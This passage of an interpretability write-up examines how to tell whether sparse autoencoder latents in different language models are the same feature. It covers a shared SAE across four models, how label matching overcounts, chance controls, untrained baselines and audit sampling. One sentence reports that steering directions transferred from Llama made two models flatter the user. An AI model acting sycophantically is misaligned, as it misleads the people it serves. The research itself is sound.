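where $z$ is the latent's activation, $d$ is its direction, and $J$ is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes at that layer. Li compared latents within one model, so $J$ was the same for both, and any difference in effect had to come from $z$ or $d$. Between two models, $J$ differs as well. In the earlier example, ablating a coffee latent made "milk" less likely in model A but not in model B, because model B's later layers got the same information from elsewhere. That is a difference in the latents' surroundings, and the latents themselves may represent the same thing.

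Substitution is useful because it tests both latents in the same model. If latent B can replace latent A inside model A, their different effects in their own models probably come from the later layers.

The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from model B by repeating an edit that worked in model A needs the latents to have the same effects in both models, regardless of why they might differ. For a catalogue of what models detect, it may be enough that the latents respond to the same inputs. Freiesleben's definition of representation would still require each latent to contribute to its own model's predictions, though not necessarily in the same way.

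## A study that compares labels, activations and effects on the same features

Most studies described so far compare only two of the three standards, such as labels with activations. Ognev and colleagues tested all three on SharedSAE, a single SAE that works with four language models. By design, latent 8319 in one model corresponds to latent 8319 in the others, so nobody has to pair the latents before comparing their labels, activations and effects.

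### One dictionary for four models

The models are Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They come from different families, and each has its own tokenizer. The researchers ran them on English web text and recorded the residual stream about 85% of the way through each model.

The researchers aligned the four models' tokens by extending the window method from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The extended method starts with a one-token span from each model. If the spans' texts differ, it keeps lengthening the shortest span until all four contain the same text. It then keeps each model's activations at the last token of its span. In 93% of cases, one token per model was enough. The researchers collected 4 million aligned positions this way.

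SharedSAE has 32,768 latents, and each model has its own encoder and decoder for all of them. A latent therefore has four encoders and four decoder directions. At each position, only 128 latents may be active. If $a_m$ is the list of latent activations that model $m$'s encoder produces, joint selection picks the 128 latents with the highest totals in

$$\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}.$$

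Dividing by the length of each list gives the models equal weight. In a test without this step, Gemma-3 supplied 93% of the total, because its activations are much larger than the other models'.

During training, the models select latents jointly about half the time. Otherwise one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. Training also requires each model's latent activations to reconstruct all four models' residual streams.

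When testing the finished SAE, the researchers let each model select its 128 latents independently. This tests agreement more fairly than joint selection, which forces the models to use the same latents. On average, all four models shared 59 of the 128 latents. With independent selection, SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much of the variance in the activations as four separately trained SAEs did.

### Labels written separately for each model

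For the label test, Ognev and colleagues chose 280 candidate latents. They picked 250 because several models used them, their activations correlated across models, and they responded to more than one token. The other 30 were single-token detectors. They then labelled 90 of the candidates four times each, using one model's strongest examples each time, and compared the four labels only afterwards.

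The labels named the same concept in all four models for 88 of the 90 latents and agreed partly for the other two. The sample included 24 latents for words, 51 for phrases or grammar, and 15 for abstract topics or patterns of discourse.

Such high agreement is less surprising given how similar the examples were. Across SharedSAE, the 50 positions that most activated a latent in one model typically included 31.5 of the top 50 in another, so the four labels often described many of the same passages. The labels could also agree without being accurate, since all four could leave out the same weaker activations.

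### Correlated activations

The median correlation between a latent's activations in two models was 0.785, and 86% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate SAE on each model and matched every latent with its most correlated partner in another model's SAE. The median correlation for these pairs was 0.428, and 35% of latents exceeded 0.5. Latents could share a partner, so one-to-one matching could not have given higher correlations.

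Some of this difference comes from training the SAEs separately. Paulo and Belrose showed that even two SAEs for the same model can learn quite different latents. When Ognev and colleagues matched two SAEs for Qwen3 that differed only in their random seed, the median correlation was 0.77. SharedSAE's latents therefore correlate across models about as strongly as separately trained latents do within one model.

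Separate SAEs did much better in Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba, averaging 0.74, but those models shared a tokenizer and training data, and the search covered every layer.

SharedSAE's agreement isn't limited to the kind of text it was trained on. On Wikipedia articles, the median correlation was still 0.72.

### Weaker agreement between effects

To compare effects, the researchers added each candidate latent's decoder direction to each model's activations, at four times the latent's typical strong activation. They recorded the 30 tokens whose logits rose most, then compared the lists between models. The median overlap was 0.19, or roughly six to ten of the 30 tokens, depending on how one calculates overlap. For mismatched latents, the median was 0.00. The same latent therefore has related effects in different models, but most of the tokens on the lists differ.

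This test covers only part of what a causal match requires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, derived a formula for the similarity between the effects of ablating two latents. It applies to two SAEs on the same model, for small changes, and when the output responds to such changes in the same way on every input. The similarity is then

$$s = \rho \cdot \cos(Jd, Jd'),$$

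where $\rho$ is again the cosine similarity of the latents' activations, $d$ and $d'$ are their directions, and $J$ again describes how the output responds to small changes. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and the cosine is 0.5, the effects have a similarity of only 0.4. The effects can't be more similar than the activations, but they can be much less similar.

The formula doesn't apply directly to different models, but it helps explain the difference between the two SharedSAE tests. The activation correlation corresponds roughly to $\rho$. The token test adds a fixed amount of a decoder direction, which bypasses the encoder, so its result depends on something closer to the second factor.

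Ognev and colleagues also calculated Arad and colleagues' input and output scores, which measure whether a latent mainly detects tokens or promotes them. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. So a latent that is good at promoting tokens in one model tends to be good at it in another, though one model's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's. These correlations don't show whether the latent promotes the same tokens in both models, since it could score high by promoting "hair" in one and "school" in the other.

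The FADE measures show a similar contrast. The researchers scored labels for 100 latents, including frequent and rare ones, in all four models. They tried two kinds of label, one written from the four models' combined activations and one chosen as the clearest of four labels written for individual models. The table shows the average correlation of the scores between models.

| Measure | Label from combined activations | Clearest label from one model |
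|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Responsiveness | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Purity | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The first three measures compare a label with a latent's activations. They correlate highly across models, so a label that fits a latent well or poorly in one model usually does the same in the others. Faithfulness, which tests whether changing the latent makes the model write about the labelled concept, is much less consistent.

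Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because faithfulness scores depend on a sample of generated text. If half of the variation in each model's scores were random, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. The measured effects therefore agree less, but the actual difference between the models can't be determined from these low values.

### Steering twelve latents in four models

The researchers also steered all four models with 12 labelled latents, ten for high-level concepts and two for particular words. They set the steering strength relative to each latent's strong activations in each model, which avoids comparing raw coefficients. The models continued 16 prompts, and language-model judges that were not told how the text had been steered rated it for the presence of the concept and for coherence (from 1 to 5).

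| Strength | Increase in concept rate | Coherence when steered | Coherence without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16–0.22 | 3.0–3.3 | 3.1–3.6 |
| 2 | 0.30–0.42 | 2.2–2.7 | 3.8–4.3 |

The coherence ratings exclude Gemma-3, which wrote poorly even without steering. The two rows used different sampling settings, which is why their unsteered ratings differ. At a strength of 4, the concept rate rose by about 0.5, but the text was no longer fluent. Steering with random latents at the same strength changed the rate by at most 0.04, so the effect depended on which latent was used.

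Latents for topics and styles worked best. At a strength of 2, those for layers of rock and for text in capital letters worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months or the years in citations, did not work at any strength. Ognev and colleagues explain this difference by distinguishing input features from output features.

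A latent labelled "month names" that doesn't make any of the four models write about months still behaves consistently across them, so the failure of the token detectors isn't evidence against the match between models. The three latents that worked in only three models are better evidence that models can use the same latent differently.

### Same feature, same label and the reverse

The 88 of 90 result shows that matched features tend to get the same label, but the study didn't test whether features with the same label tend to match. The researchers began with latents that SharedSAE had already paired, and chose most of the candidates partly because their activations correlated. Testing whether shared labels predict matches would require starting from pairs with the same label.

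The paper's table of example labels shows why the two tests could give different results. Five of its nine latents appear below, with "word-initial" left out of the labels to save space.

| Latent | Qwen3 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2727 | uppercase fragment | uppercase fragment | uppercase fragment | uppercase fragment |
| 20781 | uppercase fragment | uppercase fragment | uppercase fragment | class or gourmet |
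| 14390 | possessive form | possessive form | uppercase fragment | possessive 's or whose |
| 6418 | using or a before handheld gps | handheld gps usage | "a" or "using" | "a" or "the" |
| 5426 | "a" or "the" | "a" or "the" | "the" or "a" | "the" or "a" |

Latent 2727 would pass the first test perfectly, because it has the same label in all four models. But in Qwen3 that label also belongs to latent 20781, and in Gemma-3 to latents 20781 and 14390. Matching Qwen3 with Gemma-3 by this label gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ pairs, and only two of them match a latent with itself. Over all six pairs of models, the label produces 23 matches, of which 9 are correct.

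The 39% share comes from a few printed examples, so it isn't an estimate for the whole SAE. If more of the 32,768 latents have this label, the true share would probably be lower. Other labels may do much better. For example, only one latent in the table has the label "should".

Label matching would make both kinds of error on latent 6418. It would pair the Llama latent with latent 5426 in Qwen3, a different latent that has the same label. It would also miss that the Llama and OLMo-2 versions of latent 6418 correspond, because the OLMo-2 label is about handheld GPS devices.

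More precise wording doesn't always help. In an earlier version of SharedSAE, two latents activated on the word "United". Each latent's 15 strongest positions were the same across all four models, so both were excellent activation matches. But matching by the label "United" would produce four pairs between any two models, and two of them would be wrong. A label would have to mention whatever context distinguishes the two latents.

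Ognev and colleagues also ran a search that started from concepts instead of latents, which is closer to the reverse test. They took 13 families of concepts from earlier research and wrote eight pairs of matched texts for each. A latent qualified only if it distinguished the texts in the expected direction in all four models and its strongest activations on other text also matched the concept. Most candidates failed, some because they responded to a related topic rather than the concept.

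The paper shows six latents that passed, and even their labels don't always fit well. One is labeled "sentence-initial imperatives: calls to action", but one of its ten strongest examples in all four models is a passage about extinct animals that ends "Finding an ancient shell like this is surely not an ordinary discovery". The four models agree closely on this passage, although it contains no command. The latent may respond to something broader about how sentences begin.

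### How far the results extend

These results call for caution mainly because SharedSAE was designed to find features that several models can share. In an earlier set of experiments, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when the researchers removed the requirement to rebuild the other models' activations. Even the lower figure is partly a result of the training method, since the models still selected latents jointly. Training also rewards similar labels indirectly, because it rewards similar activations and the labels are based on those activations.

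The researchers also found only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the total, that clearly responded in one model alone. This doesn't mean that the models share nearly all their features, because joint training favours shared latents, as it does in crosscoders. SharedSAE also leaves about 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and some of that could come from features that the models don't share.

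A stronger test is to add a model after training. The researchers trained SharedSAE on three models, froze its selection of latents, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. When they did this for each model in turn, the median correlation was again 0.785, and the new model's reconstruction was on average 98% as good as with its own SAE. So the latents also worked for a model that wasn't used to select them. But the new encoder was trained to work with those latents, so the test doesn't show that the new model's own SAE would have learned them.

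Good labels were also rare. Only 10.6% of labels written from the combined activations reached a clarity of 0.9. Low rates aren't unique to SharedSAE, since the separately trained SAEs reached this level for 4.1% to 10.2% of latents. Labels for the 90 latents in the blind test agreed well, but these latents were probably easier to label than most because the researchers had selected them for consistent activations. Most latents may have no label precise enough for a reliable comparison.

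The token test, on the other hand, probably understates how similar the effects are, because it compares exact strings and so counts translations as mismatches, as with the latent for layers of rock. But some latents for pieces of words promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model, so translation doesn't explain all the low scores.

The four models are also small, and the tests used mostly English text and one depth in each model. Studies of larger models give mixed evidence. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* took a steering direction for sycophancy from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and rebuilt it in Qwen3-8B from the corresponding directions of shared latents. Steering with these directions made both models flatter the user in similar ways, so some effects transfer at that size.

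However, some models do not fit easily into a shared space. *One Adapter Pair per Model*, which connected models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, first screened candidates by mapping their activations to those of a reference model and testing how often this identified the matching text among 4,096 possibilities. Each model succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time, and the main study kept only the first group. An unselected set of models might therefore have less in common than the models in such studies.

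Ognev and colleagues conclude that "semantic transfer does not imply functional equivalence." They describe the agreement between effects as partial and suggest that each model may use the same latent somewhat differently.

Their results are more encouraging about reusing labels. They took the clearest of each latent's four labels and kept only those with a clarity of at least 0.9 in the model they came from. These labels had an average clarity of 0.89 across all four models. Since clarity can't exceed 1, they must have averaged at least about 0.86 in the other three models. A researcher with a shared SAE could therefore write a label once and often use it for several models. Two latents having the same label wouldn't prevent this, because the latent's number identifies its counterpart in each model.

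## How far label matching overcounts, and how to correct the count

Without a shared SAE, researchers may have only two lists of labels to compare, and the number of shared features they report depends partly on how they count.

### Three counts from the same labels

Suppose a label, such as "references to coffee", applies to $a = 5$ features of model A and $b = 3$ features of model B. Pairing each of the five with each of the three gives $a \times b = 15$ matches. Counting the features of A that have at least one partner gives 5, and counting those of B gives 3. If each feature can have only one partner, there are at most $\min(a, b) = 3$ matches.

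Suppose that two of the 15 pairs have no feature in common, and that within each of these pairs, both features respond to the same inputs. Suppose also that in one of the two pairs, the features have the same effect in both models.

| What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|
| All same-label pairs | 15 |
| Features of A with a same-label partner | 5 |
| One-to-one matches, at most | 3 |
| Activation matches | 2 |
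| Causal matches | 1 |

A paper could report any of these numbers as the number of shared coffee features. The one-to-one count looks closest to the truth, but if the researchers pair the features at random, each of the two activation matches has a one in five chance of being among the three pairs. On average, they would find only 0.4 of the two matches. To find both, they have to test all 15 pairs.

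When researchers add up the matched pairs for every label in a model, vague labels can dominate the total. Suppose 100 precise labels each cover one feature per model, and one vague label covers 30 features per model. The precise labels give 100 pairs and the vague one gives 900, but one-to-one matching would allow at most 130 pairs in all. Matching by keyword inflates the count even more. More than 150 latent labels in Llama 3.1 mention coffee, so a second model with as many would produce over 22,500 coffee pairs.

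Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct one-to-one count overstates the number of concepts, because it counts latents. For example, most readers may consider their two latents for the word "United" to be one feature.

### How many matches to expect by chance

Some labels will coincide even if they carry no information about which features correspond. Suppose each feature in either model gets label $k$ with probability $p_k$, independently of all the others. The probability that none of the $N$ features in model B gets label $k$ is $(1 - p_k)^N$. A feature of A therefore finds at least one partner with probability

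$$\sum_k p_k \left(1 - (1 - p_k)^N\right).$$

If there are $K$ equally common labels, this simplifies to $1 - (1 - 1/K)^N$. The table shows the result for two models with 10,000 features each, along with the approximate number of one-to-one matches expected by chance.

| Number of labels | Features of A with a partner | One-to-one matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 8,200 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 4,800 |
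| 100,000 | 9.5% | 910 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 99 |

A 90% match rate would therefore be unremarkable with 1,000 labels, but a 20% match rate with a million equally common labels would be about twenty times the rate expected by chance.

Real labels aren't equally common, so the number of different labels isn't enough to judge a match rate. Suppose half of the features have one of 500 common labels and the other half have one of a million rare ones. Almost all the features with common labels will match by chance and almost none of the others will, so the overall match rate will be about 50% despite the million rare labels. Researchers should therefore report how many features have each of the most common labels.

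One control is to shuffle the labels among model B's features and match again. The number of matches stays the same, because each label still appears as often as before, so researchers also need to test the matched pairs. If 30% of the real label matches pass an activation test and 1% of the shuffled ones do, the labels help to find corresponding features. If both rates are around 1%, they don't. A stricter version shuffles labels only among features on the same topic, to test whether a label identifies a feature or only its topic. Lan and colleagues similarly shuffled pairs within categories such as emotions.

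Chance matters in a different way when researchers already have their pairs and want to know how often the labels agree. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports both figures for a related task. One language model sorted 5,252 latent labels into four kinds, such as concepts and mathematical notation, and a second model agreed with it on 92%. The kappa was 0.80, which implies that the two would have agreed on about 60% by chance. Chance agreement is much lower for specific labels, but a result such as SharedSAE's 88 agreements out of 90 is still easier to interpret beside the rate for randomly paired latents.

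### Labels from untrained networks

Two models can also have similar labels because they process text in the same language, even if one of them has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how well automated labelling works on networks with random weights. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained token embeddings.

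Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE. On fuzzing and detection tests, the labels for the randomised models generally scored about as well as those for the trained models. Labels scored much worse in another control, which gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

The main reason seems to be that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector. An SAE can then learn latents that respond to a single token, and such latents are easy to label. For example, one latent in an untrained Pythia model responds to the token "papers". Its label mentions written documents, such as academic papers and court documents, but its strongest example is about abrasive papers. A trained model's latent for documents could have much the same label.

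Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, while in randomised models latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels well. The researchers therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that the features came from learning, not that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

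Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly accept the result and also attribute it to single-token latents. One cites a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. That experiment also produced many single-token latents, for tokens such as "span" and "file", but the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

So a trained model and an untrained one could appear to share many features when matched by label. An activation test wouldn't necessarily remove these matches, since two latents for the token "papers" do respond to the same inputs. But the matches don't support universality in any interesting sense, because they can exist without any learning. Researchers can measure the problem by repeating the comparison with an untrained copy of one model. If most of the matches still appear, the original count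 is weak evidence that training led the two models to the same features.

Image networks have no tokens to produce such easy matches. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained networks with each other and with baselines that included untrained networks, image pixels and random noise. On a measure of universality, the trained networks averaged 0.196, while the baselines scored near the noise floor (0.031 in one case).

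As a different control, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but prevented parts of the SAE from learning. In one version the decoder directions kept their random starting values, in another they could move only slightly, and in a third the encoder kept its starting weights. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A latent can therefore get a good label even if its direction is mostly determined by its random starting value, and an SAE with a different starting point needn't contain that latent.

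The restricted SAEs also did as well as trained ones on a benchmark for causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Testing each SAE separately for causal effects would therefore not expose the problem. Comparing the effects of two particular latents is a stricter test. In Li's experiments on image models, no latent passed the output test when the other SAE's directions had stayed random.

### Matches that labels miss

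Label matching can undercount at the same time, because labellers word the same feature in different ways. If two models had exactly the same features, a rule requiring identical wording might find only about an eighth of the matches, based on the five-text method's results in Boggust and colleagues' relabelling test.

Scoring the similarity of labels finds more matches but still misses some. Song and colleagues paired latents by direction across two SAEs of one model, and a language model rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. Each average rating covers 20 pairs.

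| Cosine similarity of directions | Pairs in this range | Average label similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The pairs in the last row have a high average score, 8.28, but a rule that accepted only scores of 9 or 10 would probably miss many of them. Some of those pairs may not be the same feature, since a cosine of 0.6 is a fairly loose match. Lowering the required label similarity would find more true matches but also admit more false ones.

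Matching only features whose labels score well is reasonable, but it can cause further misses because the scores are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the phrasing of the label. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation.

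On three of the study's four measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as little as they would by chance. A strict filter could therefore keep a feature in one model and drop its counterpart in the other for no good reason. Comparing repeated labels wouldn't reveal this, because the labels stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot. The choice of corpus also affected which features could be scored. Of the Pythia features, 258 had at least one activating example in the Pile but only 215 had one in Wikipedia.

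### Correcting the count with an audit

Researchers can correct for both kinds of error by testing a random sample. Suppose a team compares two models with 20,000 features each and finds 4,000 one-to-one label matches. It draws 200 of these pairs at random, runs both models on the same text, and accepts a pair if the correlation between its two features' activations is at least 0.8.

Of the 200 pairs, 60 pass, so the precision (the share of label matches that are correct by this test) is about 30%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 37%. At that rate, about 1,200 of the 4,000 matches would pass, with a 95% interval from about 960 to 1,470.

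This figure still leaves out the matches that the labels missed. To estimate those, the team draws 500 random features of model A and searches all of model B for activation matches, ignoring the labels. It finds a match for 50 of them, and label matching had already found 30 of these 50 pairs. The recall, which is the share of true matches that the labels find, is therefore about 60%. If $M$ is the number of label matches, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall, the corrected count is

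$$\frac{M P}{R} = \frac{4{,}000 \times 0.30}{0.60} = 2{,}000.$$

Label matching produced twice as many matches as really exist, yet missed 800 of the true ones. The second sample also provides a check on the corrected count, since 50 matches among 500 features suggests 2,000 among 20,000. But a recall estimated from 50 matches is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 46% to 72%, so the corrected count could be from about 1,700 to 2,600 even if the figure of 1,200 were exact.

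With a fast test such as correlation, the team could test every pair and wouldn't need the labels or the correction. Sampling is more useful for causal tests. Li's output test took about one second per pair. At that rate, testing all 400 million pairs would take more than 12 years, while testing 200 would take a few minutes. Estimating recall is harder, because searching model B for the counterparts of 500 features means testing 10 million pairs. The team would have to shortlist candidates by their activations first, and would miss any causal matches the shortlist left out.

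The sample should also cover different kinds of labels. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared unstable latents, which don't recur when an SAE is retrained, with stable ones, which do. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. Matches between labels about pieces of words may therefore fail more often than other matches.

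Suppose that 3,000 of the team's matches have labels about pieces of words, with a precision of 20%, and the other 1,000 have labels about phrases, with a precision of 60%. Each group then contains 600 correct matches, for a total of 1,200. If the team tests 100 matches from each group, it has to weight each group's precision by the group's size. An unweighted average would give 40%, and the team would report 1,600 correct matches.

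### The choice of test and threshold

The corrected count also depends on what the team accepts as a match. The same invented sample of 200 could give the following results.

| Test | Pairs that pass | Label matches that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of at least 0.5 | 110 | 2,200 |
| Correlation of at least 0.8 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Correlation of at least 0.95 | 16 | 320 |
| Same effect when ablated | 24 | 480 |

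This range is plausible, since the minimum correlations in the studies described earlier run from 0.1 to 0.95. Recall also changes with the test, so the team can't reuse the 60% from one row in another. For example, the pairs that pass the strictest test may be mostly single-token features, which may be easier to label consistently.

Two tests can even lead to opposite conclusions about the same SAEs. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared SAEs for separately trained copies of small models, including Pythia-70m. For 98% of the features, the other copy's SAE had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5. But one copy's SAE reconstructed the other copy's activations worse than predicting their average would. Rotating the activations into the first copy's axes fixed this almost completely.

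The 98% is surprising, because directions in spaces with unrelated axes shouldn't line up. The SAEs may have started from the same initial directions and moved little during training. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay close to their starting values. If that happened here, much of the 98% would come from the shared starting point rather than from the models.

Karne also recommends test sentences that keep the meaning fixed while varying the language, script or wording. An audit that used only English text would support claims only about English.

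No study found so far has taken a random sample of label matches between independently trained language models and reported what share pass an activation or causal test. Song et al. and Ognev et al. started with latents that were already paired, rather than with matching labels.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compared matching by a language model with a method based on activations. The method represented each latent by the model's internal states at the tokens where the latent was most active, weighted by activation strength. It then measured how far one latent's states would have to move to match another's. This method matched latents more accurately than the language model did, and it could separate several similar latents for adding digits. But all the latents came from different layers of one model,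 so the comparison doesn't show how precise label matching is across models. The 30% precision in the example is only illustrative, and the real figure could be much higher or lower.

### What to report

Readers can interpret a count of shared features only if they know how the researchers obtained it. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting the labelling method. It covers the corpus, the number of examples and how the researchers chose them, the number of independent draws, the name and version of the labelling model, and at least one measure of stability. Studies that match labels should also report how common the most frequent labels are.

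Researchers who count matches by label should state the pairing rule, including how similar two labels had to be and whether a feature could have several partners. They should also say whether they counted pairs, features or one-to-one matches. As controls, they should report the pass rate for shuffled labels and, if the claim is about what models learn, the result for an untrained network. They should give the share of sampled matches that pass each test, with the threshold and the sample size.

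In the invented example, the team found 4,000 one-to-one label matches among 20,000 latents per model. It tested a random sample of 200 matches, and 60 had a correlation of at least 0.8, compared with 1 of 200 after shuffling the labels. When it ablated the same 200 pairs, 24 had matching effects.
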